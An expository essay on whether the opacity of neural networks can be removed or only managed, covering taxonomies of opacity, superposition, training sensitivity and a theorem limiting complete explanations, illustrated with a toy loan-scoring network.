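# Whether the opacity of high-performing AI can be removed or only managed

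## Kinds of opacity and what removing it would mean

An AI system is opaque when people with full access to it still cannot say why it produces its outputs. Opacity is characteristic of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and many scoring tools. Engineers can inspect every number inside a network and run it as often as they like, yet they often cannot explain a particular answer. Researchers disagree about whether better methods will remove this opacity or whether people will have to work around it, partly because the word "opacity" covers several different problems.

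### How a neural network produces an answer

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A toy version might score loan applications for a bank. Its inputs are two numbers from the application form, income and existing debt, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as 0.4 and 0.7. They go to a first layer of two units, called neurons. Each neuron has its own weight for each input. It multiplies each input by the corresponding weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the total is below zero, the neuron outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the total. This output is called the neuron's activation.

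Say the first neuron has a weight of −1 for income, 2 for debt and a constant of −0.2. Its total is −0.4 + 1.4 − 0.2, or 0.8. The second has weights of 1.5 and −1 and no constant, so its total is −0.1 and its activation is 0. A final neuron multiplies the two activations by 1.5 and −0.9 and adds 0.15, for a total of 1.35. A fixed formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.35), converts this to a risk score of 0.794 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank refuses loans to anyone who scores above 0.7, so it refuses this applicant.

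Training sets those weights, starting from random values. The software feeds the record of a past borrower into the network, compares the network's score with what happened (1 for a default, 0 for a repaid loan), and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many records. The engineers choose the number of layers, the data and the measure of error, but the weights themselves result from these small corrections. Large language models follow the same principle with more elaborate layers and billions of weights. Their input is text instead of a form, and their output is a score for each possible next fragment of text.

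In the toy network, a person can still explain a high score by saying that the first neuron is active when debt is large relative to income. In a large network this kind of explanation fails, even though every weight can be inspected. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives two reasons. The weights interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of many others, and the things worth citing in an explanation may be patterns that do not match any single weight. Something like "this applicant is overstretched" could be spread over thousands of weights, each of which is also used in other calculations. Listing all the multiplications would be accurate but would help no one. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) makes a similar point about loans. Telling a refused applicant that the algorithm output a "no" gives a reason of sorts,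 but it explains the refusal about as well as "because I said so" explains to a child why there is no second piece of candy.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes not knowing why a network makes a prediction from not knowing how training produced that network. It argues that the second problem remains even for someone with full access to the learning mechanism.

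### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and mismatch

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell divided the opacity of algorithms into three kinds, and most later writers start from her division. The refused applicant could run into any of them. The bank may keep its model confidential. It may publish the model, but the applicant, who has no training in statistics, cannot understand it. Or the bank's own engineers can inspect the model but cannot connect its arithmetic to anything a person would recognise as reasoning, because the way the machine computes does not match the way people think.

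The remedies depend on the kind of opacity. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes better education and independent expert advisers to address lack of expertise, and models that people can read to address the mismatch. It is less hopeful about secrecy, because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it. The legal scholar Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, uses a similar division and thinks the law can already handle secrecy and lack of expertise, since courts can order disclosure and judges routinely call experts. For the systems he calls naturally opaque, he sees three options: developing new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions have none, or barring machines from making certain decisions.

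Only the mismatch is structural, meaning that it comes from how developers build and train the system. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque for a different reason: its maker treats the method as a trade secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess, given access, so forced disclosure would remove much of its opacity. Rost argues that even full access to weights and training logs would not do the same for the most capable current models. His wider thesis, that opacity changes in kind as systems become more capable than their overseers, rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, and he offers it as a hypothesis. The narrower point about current models doesn't depend on those ratings,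 because the developers of a large network already have everything that disclosure could give to anyone else, and they cannot explain its outputs either.

The line between lack of expertise and mismatch is not entirely clear. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people who understand how a model works may still be unable to inspect it because it has too many connections. "Illiteracy" is the wrong word for this difficulty, since more training would not help these people. It belongs with the structural kind, even though each step they would have to follow is easy.

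### Opaque to whom, and how much

Burrell classifies opacity by its source, while an older idea from the philosophy of science defines it relative to a person. In a 2009 discussion of computer simulations, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps one would need to cite to explain the result. He called it *essentially* opaque to that person if it is impossible for them, given their nature, to know all of those elements.

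Essential opacity need not be permanent, because the definition ties the impossibility to a particular kind of knower. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* describes it as a condition that lasts only while the knower has no realistic way to overcome real-world constraints. Zednik also treats the impossibility as practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power, and infers that better analytic tools can reduce what is impossible. On these readings, a network could be essentially opaque to an unaided engineer but less opaque to the same engineer with good software.

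It is also unclear which elements count. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) raises this as a dilemma for Humphreys, and it applies to the loan example too. If we divide the bank's calculation coarsely, into "form goes in, score comes out", the engineers know every element, so nothing is opaque. If we divide it into single multiplications, no human could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant to explaining anything. Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He had simulations in mind, but the proposal suits neural networks well, since it allows one model to be harder to understand than another without either being completely opaque.

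The explanation needed depends as much on who is asking as on how hard the question is. Zednik works through a loan-scoring system of this sort. The clerk who types in the application needs to know the format of the date of birth. The back-office employee who decides needs to know that 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, while a regulator wants to know whether the system has come to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. If it has, the developer who must repair it needs to know which internal quantities carry that association. Most of these people need to know how the system's behaviour relates to incomes, debts and birthplaces in the outside world, and do not need to look inside the network. A single explanation for everybody would therefore be too technical for the applicant or not detailed enough for the developer, and probably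 both.

### What counts as an explanation

People in this debate often use interpretability and explainability interchangeably. Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is the extent to which people can be given reasons for its outputs, whether or not anyone understands those workings. Usage is far from settled, and *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that financial authorities have no commonly agreed definition of explainability. American banking agencies define it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, whereas the OECD defines it by whether the people affected can understand how a result came about, so a bank could meet the first definition but not the second.

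Some models are inherently interpretable, which means that the model itself serves as the explanation. If the bank replaced its network with the rule "refuse if debt exceeds half of income, or if the applicant has missed two payments in the past year", anyone could work out the answer by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. He also warns that a model's type doesn't guarantee simulatability, because a rule list with thousands of entries or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

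Opaque models are usually explained post hoc, by a separate method applied after training. The bank's software might attribute the applicant's score of 0.794 mainly to her existing debt. That explanation may satisfy her but still be false. If the network relied on her postcode, and debt merely tends to be high there, the explanation is plausible but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model does. Lowering the debt on the form while keeping the postcode the same, then checking whether the score changes, would partly test the explanation. Lipton, discussing a European right to explanation, called it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing".

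A faithful explanation can still be very partial. "With a third less debt, you would have scored below 0.7" may be exactly true of one applicant but reveal nothing about the next. A complete explanation is a faithful one from which a person could work out the model's behaviour on every possible input. Every network already has one, because its weights and the rules of arithmetic determine every output, but nobody can read the full list of weights. Removing opacity must therefore mean providing an explanation that is shorter than the weights and in terms people can use.

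### Four claims behind "cannot be removed"

Greif divides writers on opacity into those who treat it as a technical problem with a technical solution and those who think it is an essential feature of either computation in general or certain types of AI. This division is a useful start, but "opacity cannot be removed" can mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

Opacity may mean that no short, complete explanation exists. This is a claim about the function the network computes, and it should be supported by a proof that any description below a certain length must get some inputs wrong. A short description that matched the network on every input would refute the claim for that network. If the proof covered a broad class of functions, someone would still have to show that the networks people actually train compute functions in that class. It would also matter how wrong the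 best short description is, because a summary that misjudges one loan in a million is incomplete but might still be very useful to a regulator.

Another possibility is that a short, complete explanation exists but nobody can feasibly find it. Evidence for this claim would be results from the theory of computation showing that search time grows so fast with the size of the network that no computer could finish. A method that found such explanations for networks in real use, with a practical amount of time and computing power, would count against it. But hardness results typically describe the worst case, and a network trained on ordinary loan records may be far from that. Humphreys' essential opacity, on Zednik's practical reading, fits best under this claim.

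On a third reading, "cannot" means "cannot yet", because an explanation is within reach but researchers have not found it. The current lack of explanations is little evidence for this reading, since we would also expect it if no explanation existed or if the search for one were hopeless. It would be better evidence if researchers explained part of a network and used the explanation to predict its behaviour on inputs they had not tried. The evidence would be stronger still if methods that work on small networks also worked on large ones. If the methods stall as networks grow, the pessimistic readings become more plausible.

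The fourth claim is that a model people can read would perform worse. *The Tyranny of Data?* made a cautious version of this claim in 2016, saying that readable models might be less accurate. The claim can be tested by comparing the best readable model with the best opaque one on the same task and data, with similar effort put into each. A tie on loan data would refute the claim for loan data, but it would provide little evidence about translating text or writing code, where the inputs aren't already organized into named fields.

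None of these claims settles the others. A proof that a given network has no short complete explanation would not show that a readable model must score loans less accurately, because it could compute a different, equally accurate function. The first three claims concern *complete* explanations, which the applicant does not need and the regulator may not need. A bank might be able to tell both of them something true and sufficient about a network even if no one ever explains it fully.

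### The choice for supervisors

Public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and other users of AI must act before this dispute is settled. They can require firms to remove opacity, which in practice mostly means using only models that people can read. Or they can accept some opacity and require compensating controls, such as more testing, limits on where the model may operate, or human review. Compensating controls are safeguards that a supervisor requires because nobody can explain the model well enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues lean towards the second option in finance when a complex model performs better and the firm manages the risks.

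Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the decision. Chesterman observes that medicine accepts treatments based on clinical trials even when nobody fully understands how they work, whereas a legal decision gets some of its legitimacy from how the judge reached it. A loan refusal falls between the two. The bank can check its model against thousands of past loans, much as a trial tests a drug, but a rejected applicant is asking about their own case.

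## Which properties of a network make it hard to read

Whether anyone can remove structural opacity depends partly on what causes it. Writers have attributed it to the size of neural networks, the arithmetic inside them and the way training shapes them. If a design choice causes it, designers could choose differently, but they can do much less about opacity that comes with the scale of the network or with the task.

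### Five suspects

In 2023 Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, asked which of five properties that others had blamed for opacity would be enough alone to make a model opaque. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights came from its training data. Similarly, a doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan, which explains the inference, or by citing past patients with the same symptoms, which explains where the judgment came from.

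He takes a model that people can read, adds one property, and checks whether they can still read it. Removing a property from a neural network would be less informative, because a network with two sources of opacity would stay opaque after losing one. He starts with small decision trees, which are nested if-then questions, and naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. To judge whether a product review is positive, naive Bayes combines one probability per word, which it estimates from how often that word appeared in earlier positive and negative reviews.

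Size alone can cause inference-opacity. Nobody can follow a decision tree with a million branches, however simple each branch is. But size doesn't cause training-opacity, since each probability in a giant naive Bayes model is still a proportion that anyone could recalculate by counting cases in the data.

Søgaard argues that continuity, nonlinearity and what he calls instrumentality don't make a network hard to read. Naive Bayes works with continuous quantities, and people can read it when it is small. Nonlinearity means that a change in the input need not produce a proportional change in the output. Decision trees are nonlinear, and a neuron's cut-off at zero is no harder to understand than a tax that starts above a certain income. Instrumentality means that the neurons don't stand for anything the network's designers defined. Søgaard compares such a neuron to mass, which combines volume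 and density. A small decision tree with a question about mass is still easy to read.

The remaining property, incrementality, means that training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so the result can depend on the order of the batches. Søgaard finds that this is enough to cause training-opacity, unless the training method guarantees the same result in any order. Even a network with two weights can be training-opaque, because millions of examples may have nudged each weight in an order that nobody recorded. But incrementality doesn't cause inference-opacity. A network's random starting weights could, by enormous luck, equal the final weights of a trained network. The two networks would be identical and so equally hard to read, although one had no training.

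He anticipates the objection that the five properties make a network hard to read in combination. He replies that some other learning methods combine instrumentality with incrementality, and people can still read the small models they produce. He has found no small model that is inference-opaque, and he proposes as a bold hypothesis that none exists.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is some evidence against this hypothesis. The networks perform algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and constants). Other researchers have tried to fully understand small networks that check whether brackets balance or do modular addition, but *AlgZoo* reports that the field is not close to fully understanding this collection. Søgaard's standard is lower than full understanding, and he could also reply that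 several hundred weights are already too many to count as small. But if "small" just means "small enough to read", the hypothesis is true by definition.

The larger problem with Søgaard's test is that it can only detect causes that work alone. A naive Bayes model with a million words is too big to hold in mind, but a reader can still look up "refund" and learn how strongly that word indicates a negative review. A reader who looks up a single weight in a network of the same size learns almost nothing. Both models are inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition. Size explains why nobody can grasp either model as a whole, but not why the network is hard to read even one piece at a time.

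### How a network learned and what it learned

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge drew a related distinction between how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes its weights in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned from the data by the end of training. Boge treats the two as independent because researchers can study either one without using any quantity that describes the other.

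His best example comes from particle physics. In 2018 Chang and colleagues trained networks to detect traces of a hypothetical particle. They then adjusted the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how far performance fell. For one version of the particle, removing the information about its mass left the network unable to tell signal from background. For another version, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off before the network was reduced to guessing. They learned what the networks relied on without examining the weights or following the training.

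This method works only for quantities that researchers can already name. In the particle experiment, they knew the physics in advance because they had simulated the data. If a network had found a useful pattern that no physicist had thought of, nobody would have known to remove it. Boge thinks this could happen in real discoveries, and he traces the difficulty to the property that Søgaard rules out as a cause. In the equation for a weight on a spring, one symbol stands for friction and another for frequency. The weights in a network have no assigned meanings, so a scientist cannot find out what the network has learned by looking up what each weight stands for.

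Boge also holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard is doubtful, since other learning methods produce inference-opaque models too. Boge's point about missing meanings doesn't depend on that claim, but it would be much weaker if researchers could work out afterwards what each neuron stands for.

### Three features in two neurons

Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as those in image networks that respond to curves and little else. In language models, however, neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that reacts to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names.

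A leading explanation for why networks are hard to read is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, or of the network's own computation, that the network represents internally. Others had speculated about superposition, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration of it in small trained networks.

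One of their smallest cases fits the loan example. Suppose the form has three rare yes-or-no entries, for a past bankruptcy, a guarantor and a recent move abroad, and the network must pass all three through a layer of only two neurons. It can assign each feature a pair of numbers, one for each neuron:

- bankruptcy: (1, 0)
- guarantor: (−0.5, 0.87)
- move abroad: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph these are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. When several entries are "yes", the network adds the pairs. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's own pair and adds the results. This operation, the dot product, gives 1 for a feature with itself and −0.5 for any two different features. The network then sets negative results to zero. (The two neurons themselves pass on negative values in this example, so the cut-off applies only to the readouts.)

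| Entries marked "yes" | Values of the two neurons | Readouts | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bankruptcy and guarantor | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, their arrows cancel, and the result looks the same as if none were active.

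The value of this arrangement depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each entry is "yes" on a fraction *p* of forms, independently of the others, and error is the squared difference between true and recovered values. A network that gives two features a neuron each, and always outputs the average for the third, has an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*). The shared arrangement has an error of 0.5 when exactly two entries are "yes" and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is 0.5 × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*³, or 1.5*p*²(1 + *p*). If each entry is "yes" on one form in a hundred, the expected error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.0099 without it, some 65 times as much. The two errors are equal when *p* is one third, and above that sharing is worse.

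The first neuron has no single meaning, even though it isn't faulty. It goes up by 1 for a bankruptcy and down by 0.5 each for a guarantor and a move abroad. An inspector who sees a value of −0.5 can't tell which of those two is present, and a value of 0 could mean that no entry is "yes" or that all of them are.

Elhage and colleagues trained many such networks on artificial data and varied how rare the features were. When features were common, a network with two neurons and five features kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the cut-off never stored more features than they had neurons, because the −0.5 readouts would have stayed in the output as errors that outweighed the gain from the extra features.

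Both results complicate Søgaard's verdicts. Nonlinearity doesn't make a small decision tree hard to read, but it makes superposition possible in these networks, so it can contribute to opacity in combination with other properties even though it isn't enough by itself. Making a network larger can also make it easier to read. A third neuron would do this for the loan network by letting it give each feature its own neuron.

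### Whether real networks do the same

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results from toy models would carry over to real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, says the toy models show that superposition occurs in at least some situations. It also credits them with prompting much of the later work on separating mixed features, most of which uses sparse autoencoders, tools that split a layer's activity into candidate features.

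The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats polysemantic neurons as a direct consequence of superposition. Another review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), objects that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons don't prove it. The second view is safer because neurons can respond to several features without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent two features as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features because the features lie at an angle to the neurons, but the layer has room for both, and the readouts recover them exactly in every combination. The readable features that the separating tools find in language models don't settle the matter either, since, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes, the tools can find such features where there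 is no superposition.

Researchers also dispute whether networks can calculate with features in superposition or only store them that way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats storing features and computing new ones as separate problems. Elhage and colleagues found small networks that computed absolute values while their features shared neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) contests a later example. If networks only stored features in superposition, an engineer who separated them at each layer could hope to follow the calculation between layers in readable terms. If networks also calculated in superposition, the steps would be mixed together too.

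*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports that neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can coexist in a layer, and suggests that the most important or frequent features may get their own neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that safety-critical features may need directions that overlap less with others. A supervisor shouldn't count on training alone to produce this separation. In the toy models, a feature's importance depends on how much representing it lowers the training error, and representing a rare warning sign that matters greatly to people might lower that error very little.

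### Why the training is hard to follow

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, by Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl, examines training rather than properties of the finished network like superposition. They compare training with complex systems in nature, such as the weather or populations of predators and prey, and find three shared properties that limit understanding in different ways.

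One such property is sensitivity to initial conditions. Weather forecasters struggle with it because they can't measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly. Developers know every starting weight and the exact rule for changing it, but, Stein and Raidl argue, without running the training they can't predict even roughly what a given way of setting the starting weights will lead to. In one experiment Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned its task when researchers drew the starting weights from one distribution and failed to learn it when they drew them from a slightly different one.

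Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested the sensitivity more directly. They made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, meaning that the error rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same change had much less effect later. Retracing a network's training would therefore require its exact starting weights as well as a complete record of the data order, which Søgaard says developers usually lack. Even then, a repeat run would reproduce the result without explaining it.

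The second property is feedback between weights. In the toy loan network, the correction to the first neuron's weight for debt is proportional to the neuron's outgoing weight, 1.5. The correction to the outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation, which depends on the weight for debt. Correcting either weight therefore changes the next correction to the other, and in a large network this happens among vast numbers of weights at once. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have found no usable formula for how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks, such as experiments that favour the result they hope for and statistical tests whose assumptions don't hold.

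The third property is context sensitivity, which for a network means sensitivity to its training data and their order. Stein and Raidl cite a study in which a change to one training image flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The change was too small for a person to see, so no one could have predicted its effect by looking at the image. In biology, context sensitivity also makes explanations less general, because what holds in one environment fails in another. Stein and Raidl leave open whether the same is true of training a network, since they know of no study that has checked whether explanations of learning still hold when the training data change.

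Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. They suggest that trying to reduce opacity in any way other than building interpretable models from the outset might be a "pipe dream". The evidence doesn't support claims this strong. Kwok and colleagues found that wider or shallower networks, and a gentler start to training, reduced the early sensitivity without eliminating it, so designers can at least weaken one of the three properties and still have a network that learns. Søgaard's lucky network is a good reply to the "pipe dream" claim, because someone could in principle understand what a finished network's fixed weights do without knowing how they came about. Stein and Raidl's argument supports pessimism about predicting what training will produce much better than it supports pessimism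 about understanding the finished network.

### What a designer could change

Of the causes considered so far, superposition seems to be the one designers can control most, if large networks do rely on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as avoidable, something that architectures permit and could restrict. One approach is to force most of a network's weights to zero. Such restrictions have drawbacks. In the loan example, the designer has to add a third neuron or give up one of the features. Removing the cut-off would also prevent superposition, but a network without nonlinear steps is equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it has. It can't express even a simple rule such as "refuse if exactly one of these two boxes is ticked".

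Designers can also make training repeatable by saving the starting weights and the order of the data, and they can make it less sensitive to small disturbances. Training must still be sensitive to the data, though, or the network would learn nothing from it.

Size is harder to give up, since high performance often requires large models. Søgaard recommends compressing a large network into a smaller one that behaves similarly, and he notes that engineers have removed 19 out of every 20 weights with little loss of performance. But removing that share from a network with a million weights still leaves 50,000, and large language models start with billions. Compression might also make individual neurons harder to read, if the smaller network has to represent the same features with fewer neurons.

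The number of features worth storing depends largely on the task. A bank can limit its model to twenty named facts about each applicant, but the developers of a general language model can't choose which people, places and subjects its users will write about. Most of those come up very rarely, which makes it efficient for their features to share neurons.

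## The claim that no short explanation can be complete

If a model has to keep track of a great many unrelated things, a complete account of its behaviour may have to list them all, however its designers build it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. They call it a quadrilemma because it concerns four conditions that cannot all hold at once:

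- The model works in a complex environment, where no short rule leads from the inputs to the right outputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation of the model.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that it determines the model's behaviour on every input.

An explanation that meets the last condition is complete, and Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should stop asking for one in most applications. If they are right, no such explanation exists, so better research methods won't find one.

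### Bits of complexity and bits of error

They measure the environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. The string "01" repeated a million times has very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. The shortest program that prints a record of two million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the record. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. The theorem uses a conditional version, C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the correct output y when given the input x. If the task is to copy the input, C(y|x) is tiny, however long the text.

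The measure of performance is log-perplexity. A language model assigns a probability Q(y|x) to every possible output, and its log-perplexity on a case is −log Q(y|x), where y is the right output. Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits. A model that gives the right output a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one that gives it 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, so lower is better.

An explanation, e, is a piece of text. It counts as completely faithful if a fixed interpretation program can calculate the probability of every output from it, to any desired precision. Requiring such a program rules out explanations like the name "Model 7", which might pick out exactly one model but doesn't let anyone work out that model's behaviour.

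Suzuki and Wang base their impossibility proof on the assumption that people can't interpret a text that is too long to read, so they don't need to define interpretability. They calculate that someone who read English non-fiction day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with a billion weights, which is small for 2026, takes up 16 billion bits in a standard format, which would take four years to read.

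### The inequality and its proof

For every model, every input x, every output y and every completely faithful explanation e of what the model does with x, the theorem states that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the maximum number of bits per character (7 for plain English text), and c is a constant that is the same for all models, inputs and outputs. If the right output is complex, either the log-perplexity must be large or the explanation must be long. The same inequality holds for averages over many cases.

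The proof works because an explanation, together with a short code for the output, is a description of the output. Suppose a program contains the explanation e and has to print y from x. The program can calculate the probability that the model gives to each possible output. It then divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each output, with each stretch as long as its output's probability. Any number inside a stretch identifies the output, and longer stretches need fewer digits. An output with probability 1/8 needs about 3 binary digits, and in general y needs about −log Q(y|x) digits plus a few more.

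The finished program contains the explanation, the digits for y and some fixed decoding instructions. It prints y, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does, whose length is C(y|x). The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) is the length added by marking where the explanation ends and the digits begin, and c accounts for the fixed instructions.

Suppose the right answer to a question has a complexity of 3,000 bits and L is 7. The figures below ignore c because nobody knows its value.

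| Log-perplexity of the model on this answer | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 426 characters |
| 1,000 bits | 283 characters |
| 2,000 bits | 141 characters |
| 3,000 bits | 0 characters |

If the log-perplexity is 1,000 bits, the explanation has to supply roughly the other 2,000. At 283 characters, L|e| is 1,981 and the logarithmic term adds about 22, for a total of 2,003, compared with only 1,996 at 282 characters. If the answer consists of 250 fragments of text, a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits means that the model gave each correct fragment a probability of about one in sixteen.

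### How much the bound requires for one case

An explanation of 283 characters takes about 16 seconds to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume, so it is hardly beyond human understanding. Different numbers would not change this much, because a program can always print a text by quoting it in full, so C(y|x) cannot exceed the length of the output by more than a constant. For a single case, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. A 3,000-character page of output requires at most about a page of explanation, which takes three minutes to read. The output would have to be as long as a novel to require a full working day of reading.

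For a yes-or-no loan decision, the bound is trivial, because the complexity of "no" is a small constant. The definition only requires an explanation to give the probabilities of the outputs, so "this application is refused with certainty" would be a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with the application, even though it explains very little to the refused applicant.

The constant c weakens the bound further, because in the proof it is negative and includes three times the length of the interpretation program. An interpretation program of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) would cancel all 3,000 bits in the illustration. Tightening one step in the proof would reduce the factor from three to about one, but a program of 375 bytes would then be enough to cancel them. A program that could interpret explanations in ordinary English would be far larger than either.

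Complexity that the model cannot predict doesn't lengthen the explanation either. Suppose a model has to guess the results of 1,000 fair coin flips. The complexity of the results is about 1,000 bits, and so is the best log-perplexity any model can expect. The explanation only has to supply the difference between the two, so "each flip is heads with probability one half" is both short and complete.

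Suzuki and Wang answer the suspicion that this difference is always small with a task that has one input and one right output, a long string without any pattern. A model that produces the string with certainty has a log-perplexity of zero, however complex the string is, so the difference can be arbitrarily large. But the string must be about as long as the difference, so even this example doesn't require an explanation much longer than the output. The example also leaves open whether any real task resembles it.

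### One explanation for a million cases

A complete explanation of a whole model has to cover every input. Suzuki and Wang remark that such an explanation cannot be much shorter than the explanation for any single input, but this gives only the same weak bound. A stronger bound follows if we treat a batch of a million questions as one input and the list of a million answers as one output, which Suzuki and Wang's definitions allow.

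Suppose a language model has stored the exact birthdates of a million people, spread evenly over a century. One date has a complexity of about 15 bits, so the bound for a single question is two or three characters, and subtracting the constant leaves no bound at all. All the dates together have a complexity of about 15 million bits, provided nobody can derive them from the names or from one another. If the model answers every question with certainty, a complete explanation needs at least 2.2 million characters, or about 33 hours of reading. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly changes that minimum.

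The bound grows like this only if the right answers are jointly complex, meaning that no short program could print them all from the questions, and the model still predicts them well. Lending may not meet these conditions. If defaults depend on a short rule and on luck, the luck adds as much to the best model's log-perplexity as it adds to the complexity of the outcomes, and the explanation only has to state the rule. The bound also cannot exceed the length of the complete explanation that a network's weights already provide.

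General language models probably do satisfy the assumption, since they answer questions about countless people, places and events that don't follow from one another. Suzuki and Wang admit that nobody can in practice calculate the complexity of such a task. They hypothesize that no short program could do the work of a large language model, and point out that computers wrote text poorly until large models arrived. That is fairly weak evidence, because a short program may exist that nobody has found. The birthdates are a better reason to believe the hypothesis, since no short program could reproduce a large store of arbitrary facts.

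They are also a reason to doubt that a long explanation is always obscure. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that people can understand a long text if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, which the theorem would rule out too. A telephone directory is a harder case for them, because it is irregular and has no short equivalent, but anyone can use it. Similarly, "the model finds the name in this table and gives the date next to it" would be clear even if nobody read the whole table. A very long explanation is hard to understand only if readers can't consult it a piece at a time, and the theorem doesn't address whether they can.

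### A limit on the task

The inequality doesn't involve layers, neurons or weights, so it would apply equally to a decision tree or a handwritten rule list. It doesn't depend on superposition or the other properties that make networks hard to read. If a task is complex enough, no model that does it well has a short, complete explanation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think neural networks are more opaque than other models with the same performance.

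Because the result is this general, it also rules out a different model that performs equally well and is short enough to read, for tasks that satisfy the quadrilemma's assumption. Any model with a short complete explanation must have a higher log-perplexity on those tasks. Suzuki and Wang accept that people sometimes want such a model anyway as a simpler substitute, and they regard this as giving up performance to keep a complete explanation.

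A user can also change the environment, as a bank does when it limits its model to a few named facts about each applicant. Many organisations choose how broad a task to give a model, although Suzuki and Wang treat complexity as unavoidable.

### Explanations that are wrong somewhere

The theorem covers only explanations that are right about everything. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation and leave two questions to future work: how to measure the faithfulness of a partial explanation, and what limits apply to it. This matters because a short description is sometimes enough if small errors are allowed.

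In one of their own appendices, they consider a more obvious measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities of the outputs, and use an example to show why it fails. They start from a simple rule for the probabilities and move a tiny amount of probability onto one extremely complicated output. An exact description of the new probabilities must include that output, so it can be arbitrarily long. But a model that follows the original simple rule still predicts almost perfectly.

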